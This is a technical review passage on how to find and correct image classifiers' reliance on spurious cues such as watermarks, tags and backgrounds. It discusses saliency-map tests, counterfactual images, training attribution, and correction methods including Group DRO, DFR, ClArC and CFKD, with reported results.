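Cardozo and colleagues propose to replace the similarity score with a test of information. They train a classifier to decide, from a map alone, whether it came from a flawed or a sound network. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the two collections of maps differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so the researchers report accuracy instead, with 50% as chance.

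The cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on synthetic pictures of simple shapes. They fitted the classifier to maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps.

| Collection | Cue | All pictures | Unmarked pictures from classes not tied to the cue |
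|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 59.0% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The last column is the most surprising because its pictures contain no cue and belong to classes the cue never marked. People saw no obvious sign of the flaw in the 3dshapes maps, but the classifier identified the flawed networks almost perfectly.

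This shows that the maps can contain information about a cue that nobody can see in them, but it doesn't give engineers a way to find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 140 correctly labelled networks, and the researchers had to choose the cue before they could produce the flawed ones. They trained a separate classifier for each cue, so we don't know whether one trained on stripes would recognise a network that relied on a square. An engineer usually has one network, no labels and more complicated pictures.

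### What 200 people concluded

People might notice things that a similarity score misses. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other.

| What participants saw | Not warned, sound network | Not warned, flawed network | Warned, sound network | Warned, flawed network |
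|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the flawed network. Even among participants who were warned, only the TCAV group gave it a median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

The results do not fit the claim that the explanations were entirely ineffective. Without a warning, the median rating for the flawed network was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions only, and the differences were statistically significant. With influential training pictures, the lower rating looks like general caution, since participants also gave the sound network a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they rated the sound network one point higher than the flawed one, but that difference is too small to keep a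 flawed classifier out of use.

Ribeiro and colleagues got a clearer result with the wolf classifier, but snow is easier to suspect as a cue than a tag or a blurred background.

### Judging features instead of pictures

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training pictures in each, so nobody can inspect a map for every picture. Singla and Feizi therefore asked crowd workers to judge internal features of a network, as described at the start. To choose five features per class, Singla and Feizi multiplied the average activation of feature $j$ on pictures that the network assigned to class $i$ by the weight that connects the feature to the class's logit:

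$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

This is the feature's average contribution to the logit. For each feature, the workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps of where it responded. The heatmaps were sometimes ambiguous, so the workers also saw versions of the pictures that the researchers had altered to increase the activation. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the alterations strengthened the wires, which showed that the feature responded to them.

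*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one such pair. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. Five workers judged each pair, which made about 25,000 judgements, far fewer than the more than a million maps they would have had to inspect to cover every picture.

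Finding a spurious feature in one network does not prove that another relies on it. Singla and Feizi therefore added noise to the highlighted regions and tested an ordinary network. It classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise in any spurious region, such as the water, reduced this accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any core region, such as the head, reduced it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise in at least one spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in at least one core region. This criterion is lenient because the two regions compared can be the most damaging spurious one and the least damaging core one, but the drake result doesn't depend on it.

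The method found these cues without anyone listing them in advance, which the examiners in Adebayo and colleagues' study could not do. But Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss cues without a location in the picture, such as gender. Choosing features by their contribution to one logit may also leave out a cue that only separates two similar classes, like the watermark in the three-class example.

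In a task with many classes, whether a cue is spurious also depends on the class. Singla and colleagues describe a feature that probably responds to mountains. It was core for the mountain, valley and volcano classes but spurious for ibexes, marmots and skis. Removing it from the network would harm performance on the classes for which it is core. Even a spurious cue can be useful in some pictures. For example, when a flame is so bright that it hides the matchstick, the flame is good evidence that a matchstick is there.

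### Noise tests that disagree with the maps

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared noise tests with saliency maps directly. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes, such as birds, ships and trucks, and had workers outline the objects. This collection is called RIVAL10. They then added noise to either the object or the background and measured accuracy in each case, $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$. With $\bar{a}$ as the average of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

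$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A network that is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object scores 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A negative score means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object.

The scores varied widely among networks that were all at least 90% accurate on clean pictures. For example, convolutional networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had much lower scores than ordinary ones. But Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects about equally for all kinds of network, so an engineer choosing between two networks by their maps would have missed a large difference in how much they depended on backgrounds.

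A noise test is also an imperfect standard, because how much a network's performance drops when a region becomes noisy depends partly on how robust the network is to noise in general. Moayeri and colleagues adjusted for this with the denominator and got similar results after equalising the total noise in the two regions, but these steps cannot remove the problem entirely. Their overlap measure also loses a lot of detail, because it reduces each map to pixels above or below half of the maximum.

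The maps were more useful for finding suspicious pictures. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the pictures by how much more importance the maps gave to the object than to the background, then looked at the lowest-ranked ones. They found that networks were using water and coasts to recognise ships. Without having been told to look for branches, they also found that networks were using twigs and branches to recognise birds. The ranking needed an outline for every object, but it reduced thousands of maps to a few worth looking at.

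### Removing one patch at a time

In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) measure each region's effect without using gradients. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, called tokens, and can process the picture with some of them missing. A convolutional network needs something to fill the gap, and it can treat the filling as evidence. In one of their examples, a convolutional network classified a partly masked panda as a football.

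They used transformers with 196 tokens. For each token $k$, they removed it and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class:

$$z_k = |p - p^{(-k)}|$$

They then divided the largest change outside the object's bounding box by the largest change inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the box. They used high ratios to find ImageNet pictures in which the transformer responded mainly to a watermark.

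They also removed the patches that each method ranked as most important. For a transformer trained in the usual way with labels, removing the 20 patches their own method ranked highest changed the probability of the correct class by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM. The comparison favours their method, which ranks patches by the same change in probability that the test measures, but it does show that Grad-CAM overlooked patches that mattered.

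The class "space bar" had one of the three highest average ratios on correctly classified pictures for all three transformers tested, between 2.56 and 4.99. It is also one of the three classes for which all five features Singla and Feizi examined were spurious. This agreement is encouraging because the methods and networks were very different. But the labels may be the main cause. Kang and colleagues point out that ImageNet has almost identical pictures under "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard", and a transformer is unlikely to learn from these which key the label refers to.

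The method cannot flag a cue inside the bounding box, so it would miss a network's reliance on an animal's colour. It could also miss repeated cues. If a picture has two watermarks and either is enough for the network's prediction, removing a patch from one may change nothing. The method also needs a box around every object and 196 extra passes through the network for every picture.

### Describing a class in words

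*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires neither boxes nor access to the inside of the network. An image generator turns a short text description into a picture, and the classifier under examination returns its probability for the class of interest. One language model suggests how to change the description to raise that probability, and another rewrites it. After many rounds, the method returns the words that went with the highest probabilities.

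If "bamboo forest" ranked among the best descriptions for a class of bird, an engineer who hadn't thought of bamboo beforehand would have a suspicion to test. The engineer would also have one list to read per class instead of one map per picture. Carnemolla and colleagues report that the method revealed spurious correlations on Waterbirds and CelebA and was competitive with methods that use a network's weights or training data.

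The approach should work best for cues that have a name and that the generator can draw. A trace left by a scanner or by resizing has no name, and the generator can't draw it. Image generators also have correlations. A generator asked for a duck will probably add water, so the words alone may not show whether the duck or the water raised the probability.

### How much depends on the number of classes

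Two of the difficulties described here clearly grow with the number of classes. The first is that an engineer has more outputs to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class tied to the cue, but an engineer who doesn't know the cue can't identify that class. This should rarely have mattered in their own experiments, because adding the cue moved more than 85% of pictures into the tied class. For those pictures, the usual map of the predicted class was already the right one.

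The second problem is that a cue may separate only some of the classes, so a saliency map of one logit mostly shows evidence that several classes share. The hospital tag is a poor test of this problem because it separated one age group from all four others. The experiments with contrastive maps of similar bird species are much better evidence for it.

The other difficulties, such as cues that overlap the object or have no fixed location, also occur with two classes. An examiner who has never thought of hospital tags is no better prepared to notice one in a two-class task. Most of the failures that Adebayo and colleagues recorded seem to be of this kind, since they involved blur, pictures without the cue, or people who had not been warned.

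None of the studies described here varied only the number of classes. The two-class and multi-class results come from separate studies, which also used different pictures, cues, explanation methods and examiners. To test the effect of the number of classes directly, researchers could train two networks on the hand X-rays, with the same tag on the same pictures. One would separate the pre-puberty category from all other ages, and the other would separate all five categories. Researchers could then compare the networks' saliency maps.

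## Tests and training methods that go beyond the dataset

An engineer can find out whether a network relies on a cue by changing that cue and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a 20% probability of being a dog, and 85% after someone pastes in the watermark. The watermark's effect on this picture is 65 points:

$$\Delta = f(x_{\text{with cue}}) - f(x_{\text{without cue}})$$

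The average of this difference over many pictures measures how much the network relies on the watermark. The spurious score used on the hand X-rays is a version of this measure that counts how many answers change.

A saliency map only estimates a cue's effect, and several saliency methods highlight a watermark that the network barely uses. Changing the cue and comparing the network's outputs measures the effect directly. This test also works for cues that a map shows poorly, such as an animal's colour, a blurred background or a missing watermark. However, someone must first think of the cue to change.

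Inserting a cue shows whether it can change an answer on its own, and removing it shows whether the answer for a particular picture depends on it. Removing the tag from a horse picture may change nothing if the horse is clearly visible, while adding it to a picture of a car may be enough to produce the answer "horse". Swapping the background removes one cue and inserts another. In Waterbirds, the same kind of bird appears against both land and water backgrounds, so a difference in accuracy between the two measures reliance on the background.

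The measured effect of an image edit includes the edit's side effects. A pasted tag adds sharp edges, and the network may treat the shape of a black rectangle as evidence. In one case, a network classified a partly masked panda as a football. A simple control is to paste a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place and subtract its effect from the measured one.

### Two classifiers that look at the same nose

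A counterfactual image is an altered picture that changes a classifier's output but still looks plausible. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, make such images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code $z$ and rebuilds the picture $D(z)$ from it. They move the code in the direction that lowers the output of a classifier $f$:

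$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

They increase $\lambda$ until the output, which lies between 0 and 1, has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Then they give the original and altered pictures to a second classifier $g$ and compute the relative change:

$$\frac{g(D(z_\lambda)) - g(D(z_0))}{f(D(z_\lambda)) - f(D(z_0))}$$

If $f$ drops by 0.6 and $g$ drops by 0.3, the relative change is 0.5. If $g$ rises by 0.3 instead, it is −0.5.

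Cohen and colleagues applied this to classifiers for facial attributes in CelebA, including "pointy nose" and "big nose". Saliency maps from three methods highlighted the nose for both attributes, so the maps didn't reveal that the classifiers were detecting different things. The altered pictures showed the difference. When the researchers lowered the pointy-nose score, the big-nose score went up, with an average relative change of −0.86 on held-out pictures. In the other direction it was −0.42.

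Label counts would also have been misleading for some pairs of attributes. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training labels, but altering a face to lower its big-nose score left the "male" score unchanged on average. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the labels, yet lowering the pointy-nose score also lowered the smiling score, with a relative change of 0.29.

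Some of that 0.29 may come from the autoencoder, which could have trouble changing a nose without changing the mouth. To check the method, the researchers built a classifier with a known flaw by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to the "smiling" score. On one example picture, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. An older method, which alters the pixels directly, covered the face in small, unrealistic swirls. These lowered the flawed classifier's score but did not change the eyebrow score, so the older method would not have revealed the flaw.

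A realistic picture can mislead too. The test can't reveal a cue that the autoencoder can't draw. The second classifier may also be flawed. A "cow" classifier and a "chicken" classifier will seem to share a concept if both respond to beaches. And if a "cow" classifier responds only to beaches while a "beach" classifier responds only to cows, changing the beach will not affect the "beach" classifier, and the test will find no connection.

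### Tracing an answer to part of a training picture

When the cue is missing from the test picture, it may be easier to look for it in the training set. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to regions of particular training pictures. They first compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, once for the test picture and once for each training picture, and measure how well the two gradients agree:

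$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

A small training step on the training picture would also lower the loss on the test picture if $S$ is positive, and raise it if $S$ is negative. The method takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture, which gives a saliency map of that picture that depends on the test picture. For a training picture of a person with a dog, the map highlights the dog if the test picture shows a dog and the person if it shows a person.

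Bacha and George checked these maps on 1,000 pairs of pictures from CIFAR-10. They kept the highest-scoring pixels of a training picture, replaced the others with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. With 10% of the pixels kept, the loss on the test picture fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for randomly chosen pixels. The advantage was statistically significant with up to 60% of the pixels kept.

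They also trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted the animal, which did not reveal the cause. The new method picked out training pictures of sheep with the square and highlighted the square in them. The examiner could start from an ordinary misclassified sheep, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with influential training pictures required starting from a tagged picture.

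A bright red square stands out in any picture, so a gradient map might have highlighted it even if the network didn't rely on it. Bacha and George partly answer this objection by varying how many training pictures had the square. As the network relied on the square more, the square's pixels received more importance. They did not test a square that was equally common on sheep and cows, which would be the best control. The method also requires the training set, which outside auditors often don't have.

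### Training for the worst group

Once an engineer knows that a network uses a spurious cue, there are several ways to train it differently. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the network does worst:

$$\min_f \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In the original set of 2,000 dogs and cats, a network that used only the watermark lowered its average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. Its loss was 0.22 on the two large groups but 1.61 on the two small ones. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, so it favors giving each class a 50% probability, which has a loss of 0.69 in every group, over relying on the watermark. From that 50% baseline, the network can lower the loss in all four groups only by using features of the animal itself.

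In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gradually increases the weight of those with a high loss. It can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, because networks usually generalise worse from small groups. With $C = 1$, a group of 8 pictures gets an extra 0.35 and a group of 392 gets 0.05. As with reweighting, a large network can memorise the small groups, so the method needs early stopping or strong weight decay (a penalty on large network weights). It also needs a group label for every training and validation picture.

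Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified, so it needs no group labels in training. If the first network has learned the watermark rule, it will misclassify the 200 unmarked dogs and 200 marked cats. Giving these pictures four times the weight has the same effect as balancing the groups. But if the first network memorises the training set, it makes no mistakes, so JTT has no examples to give extra weight to. If it fails on blurred or mislabelled pictures, the second network will train mostly on those.

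Cohen and colleagues measured how much networks trained in these ways on Waterbirds still shared with a classifier that recognises water. They measured AUC on birds chosen because they weren't on their usual background.

| Training | Relative change with "water" classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Group DRO reduced reliance on the background, but JTT did not. The relative changes are rough because the autoencoder was poor at altering birds, but the AUC doesn't depend on the autoencoder and supports the same conclusion. The JTT result comes from a single network, which is not enough to dismiss the method.

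### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on the assumption that a network trained on biased data has also learned the core cue and merely gives the spurious cue too much weight in its last layer. The engineer freezes the other layers and retrains the last one on a small set with groups of equal size. This takes minutes and needs group labels only for the small set and for validation. DFR works best when the small set contains pictures that the network has not trained on. In the original experiments, the balanced set was a quarter of the size of the training set.

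Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, propose a related method that needs no group labels. They average the activations of each class and assign a picture to the rare group if its activations are closer to another class's average than to its own. They then estimate what each class's average would be in balanced data by taking the midpoint between the averages of its rare and common groups. They train a simple transformation to move each picture's activations towards its class's midpoint, then retrain the classifier.

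They prove that this separates the groups in a simplified model where a share $\rho$ of the examples agree with the spurious cue and the cue's signal is $B$ times as strong as the core cue's. The condition is equivalent to

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$$

In the two-cue example of gradient descent, this is also the condition for the spurious contribution to grow faster than the core one at the start of training. If the spurious cue is right 90% of the time, its signal must be at least 1.12 times as strong as the core cue's. The proof therefore covers cues that dominate a network, but not weak or rare ones like the red glove in ten dog pictures. Li and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved by about 20% on average across four image and text tasks and a medical dataset.

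### Penalties, projections and new pictures

Another approach is to penalise the network for giving the wrong explanation. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, an early method of this kind, an expert marks the part of each picture that should not matter, and the training loss goes up if the saliency map highlights that part. The method needs a mask for each picture and can't help with a cue that overlaps the object.

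RR-ClArC applies the penalty inside the network instead. The engineer labels which pictures contain the cue and computes the direction $v$ in which a layer's activations $a$ differ between pictures of one class with and without it. The network then trains on

$$L + \lambda\,(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss. If moving the activations one unit along $v$ would change the score by 3, the penalty is $9\lambda$. A related method, P-ClArC, sets the component of the activations along $v$ to the same value for every picture, so that later layers cannot tell whether the cue was there. Both methods assume that the cue corresponds to one direction and that the core cue lies in another.

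Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD, adds training pictures. A generator alters each picture until the flawed network changes its answer, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the class has changed. If the network answers "dog" because the generator added a watermark to a cat, the teacher says "cat", and the altered picture joins the training set with that label. These pictures fill groups that were nearly empty, such as cats with watermarks. The method needs no group labels, and the teacher doesn't have to know about the watermark in advance.

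### Five methods on very little data

In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They trained one flawed network for each dataset and applied all five methods to it.

Each task has two classes and one known spurious cue. In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the network classifies the brightness of a small square, and the spurious cue is the brightness of the background. Two tasks use CelebA. In one, the network classifies whether a person is smiling, and the cue is the opacity of an added watermark. In the other, it classifies whether the person has blond hair, and the cue is gender. Camelyon17 has images of tissue with and without cancer from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. Follicles has images of ovarian follicles at two growth stages, which correlate with size.

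The researchers limited each dataset to 800 training and 200 validation pictures, except for Follicles, which they used unchanged. In the symmetric versions, the cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric versions, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. A rare group therefore had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test pictures. Every method that needs group labels was given correct ones.

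| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
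| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Average | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 35.8% |

Delzer and Bender rank CFKD first and RR-ClArC second, mainly because CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. Its lead is narrower on worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three, and their averages differ by three points. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, since the rare group in the blond-hair test set had only 165 pictures.

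CFKD's first place calls for some caution, partly because Bender is one of its inventors. The study also replaced the human expert with a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods never received. With a human expert, CFKD would take a lot of work. The expert would have had to judge 4,000 pictures, four altered versions of each of the 1,000 originals, while the other methods needed at most 1,000 group labels.

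### What went wrong

CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find out why. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generator had changed the cancer or only the colour.

DFR did badly because it had hardly anything to retrain on. For every dataset except Follicles, its balanced set consisted of 32 pictures from the training set, which most of the flawed networks had already memorised, so the loss was close to zero. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 pictures per group and the network started with 81.6% of them right, it came first. The study gave DFR no new pictures, to keep the comparison fair, so its low average is weak evidence of how it performs with a held-out set. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, since engineers normally use it from the start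 of training.

Choosing between trained networks was also hard. With two validation pictures in a rare group, one picture changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, and a network that gets half of such pictures right has a one in four chance of getting both right. The problem was worst for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC because they have many settings to try. For asymmetric blond hair, P-ClArC scored best on the validation pictures when applied near the input, but best on the test pictures when applied to a layer in the middle of the network.

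The researchers also tried training without correct group labels. They grouped saliency maps by similarity, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with the horses, and used the groups as labels. This worked well only for Squares. Of 30 unsmiling faces assigned to the group with a bold watermark, only six belonged there. For blond hair, the method produced no usable labels. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling rose from 4.8% with the correct labels to 40.8% with these inaccurate ones, which suggests that much of any single result was luck.

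### Correcting the map and correcting the network

RR-ClArC's results show that penalising a network's sensitivity to a labelled cue can help, but not that a network generalises better because its saliency map looks better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested that second idea in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks in several ways to ignore everything outside masks that mark the relevant part of an image. This improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but how far the saliency maps moved towards the masks wasn't strongly related to how well the networks generalised. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation isn't always in a particular part of the image.

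A penalty on a network's saliency map can change what the network learns in ways that the map does not show. This is consistent with the mixed results that Piland and colleagues got from training networks on human-marked regions. The map is therefore a poor measure of whether the penalty worked, and an insertion test or worst-group accuracy is a better one.

### Suppressing one cue and strengthening another

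All these comparisons deal with one spurious cue at a time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The network has to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object usually match the class. Methods that suppressed one of these cues often made the network rely more on the other. The researchers also found a spurious cue that occurs naturally in ImageNet, a watermark that many models used to recognise cartons.

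Gradient starvation is a likely explanation. Once a penalty makes the background useless, the loss rises and the second object becomes the easiest way to lower it. The networks that began to rely on scale when colour stopped being a cue behaved the same way.

Group DRO and DFR can protect against both cues if someone labels both, which means eight groups instead of four. The method in *Let Samples Speak* needs no labels, but it divides each class into only two groups, so it may find the stronger cue and miss the weaker one. CFKD looks more promising in principle, because its generator makes several altered copies of each picture, each with a different feature changed. Delzer and Bender did not test it against two cues, since they studied only one cue in each dataset.

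Their data still contained other cues. In symmetric Camelyon17, a black bar covered part of some images, all from the same class. In the blond-hair task, the saliency maps clustered by background colour instead of gender. The researchers had no labels for either cue, so nobody knows whether correcting for hospital colour or gender made the networks rely more on these cues. Inserting the black bar into tissue images and testing the networks on them before and after each correction would have answered the question for that cue.
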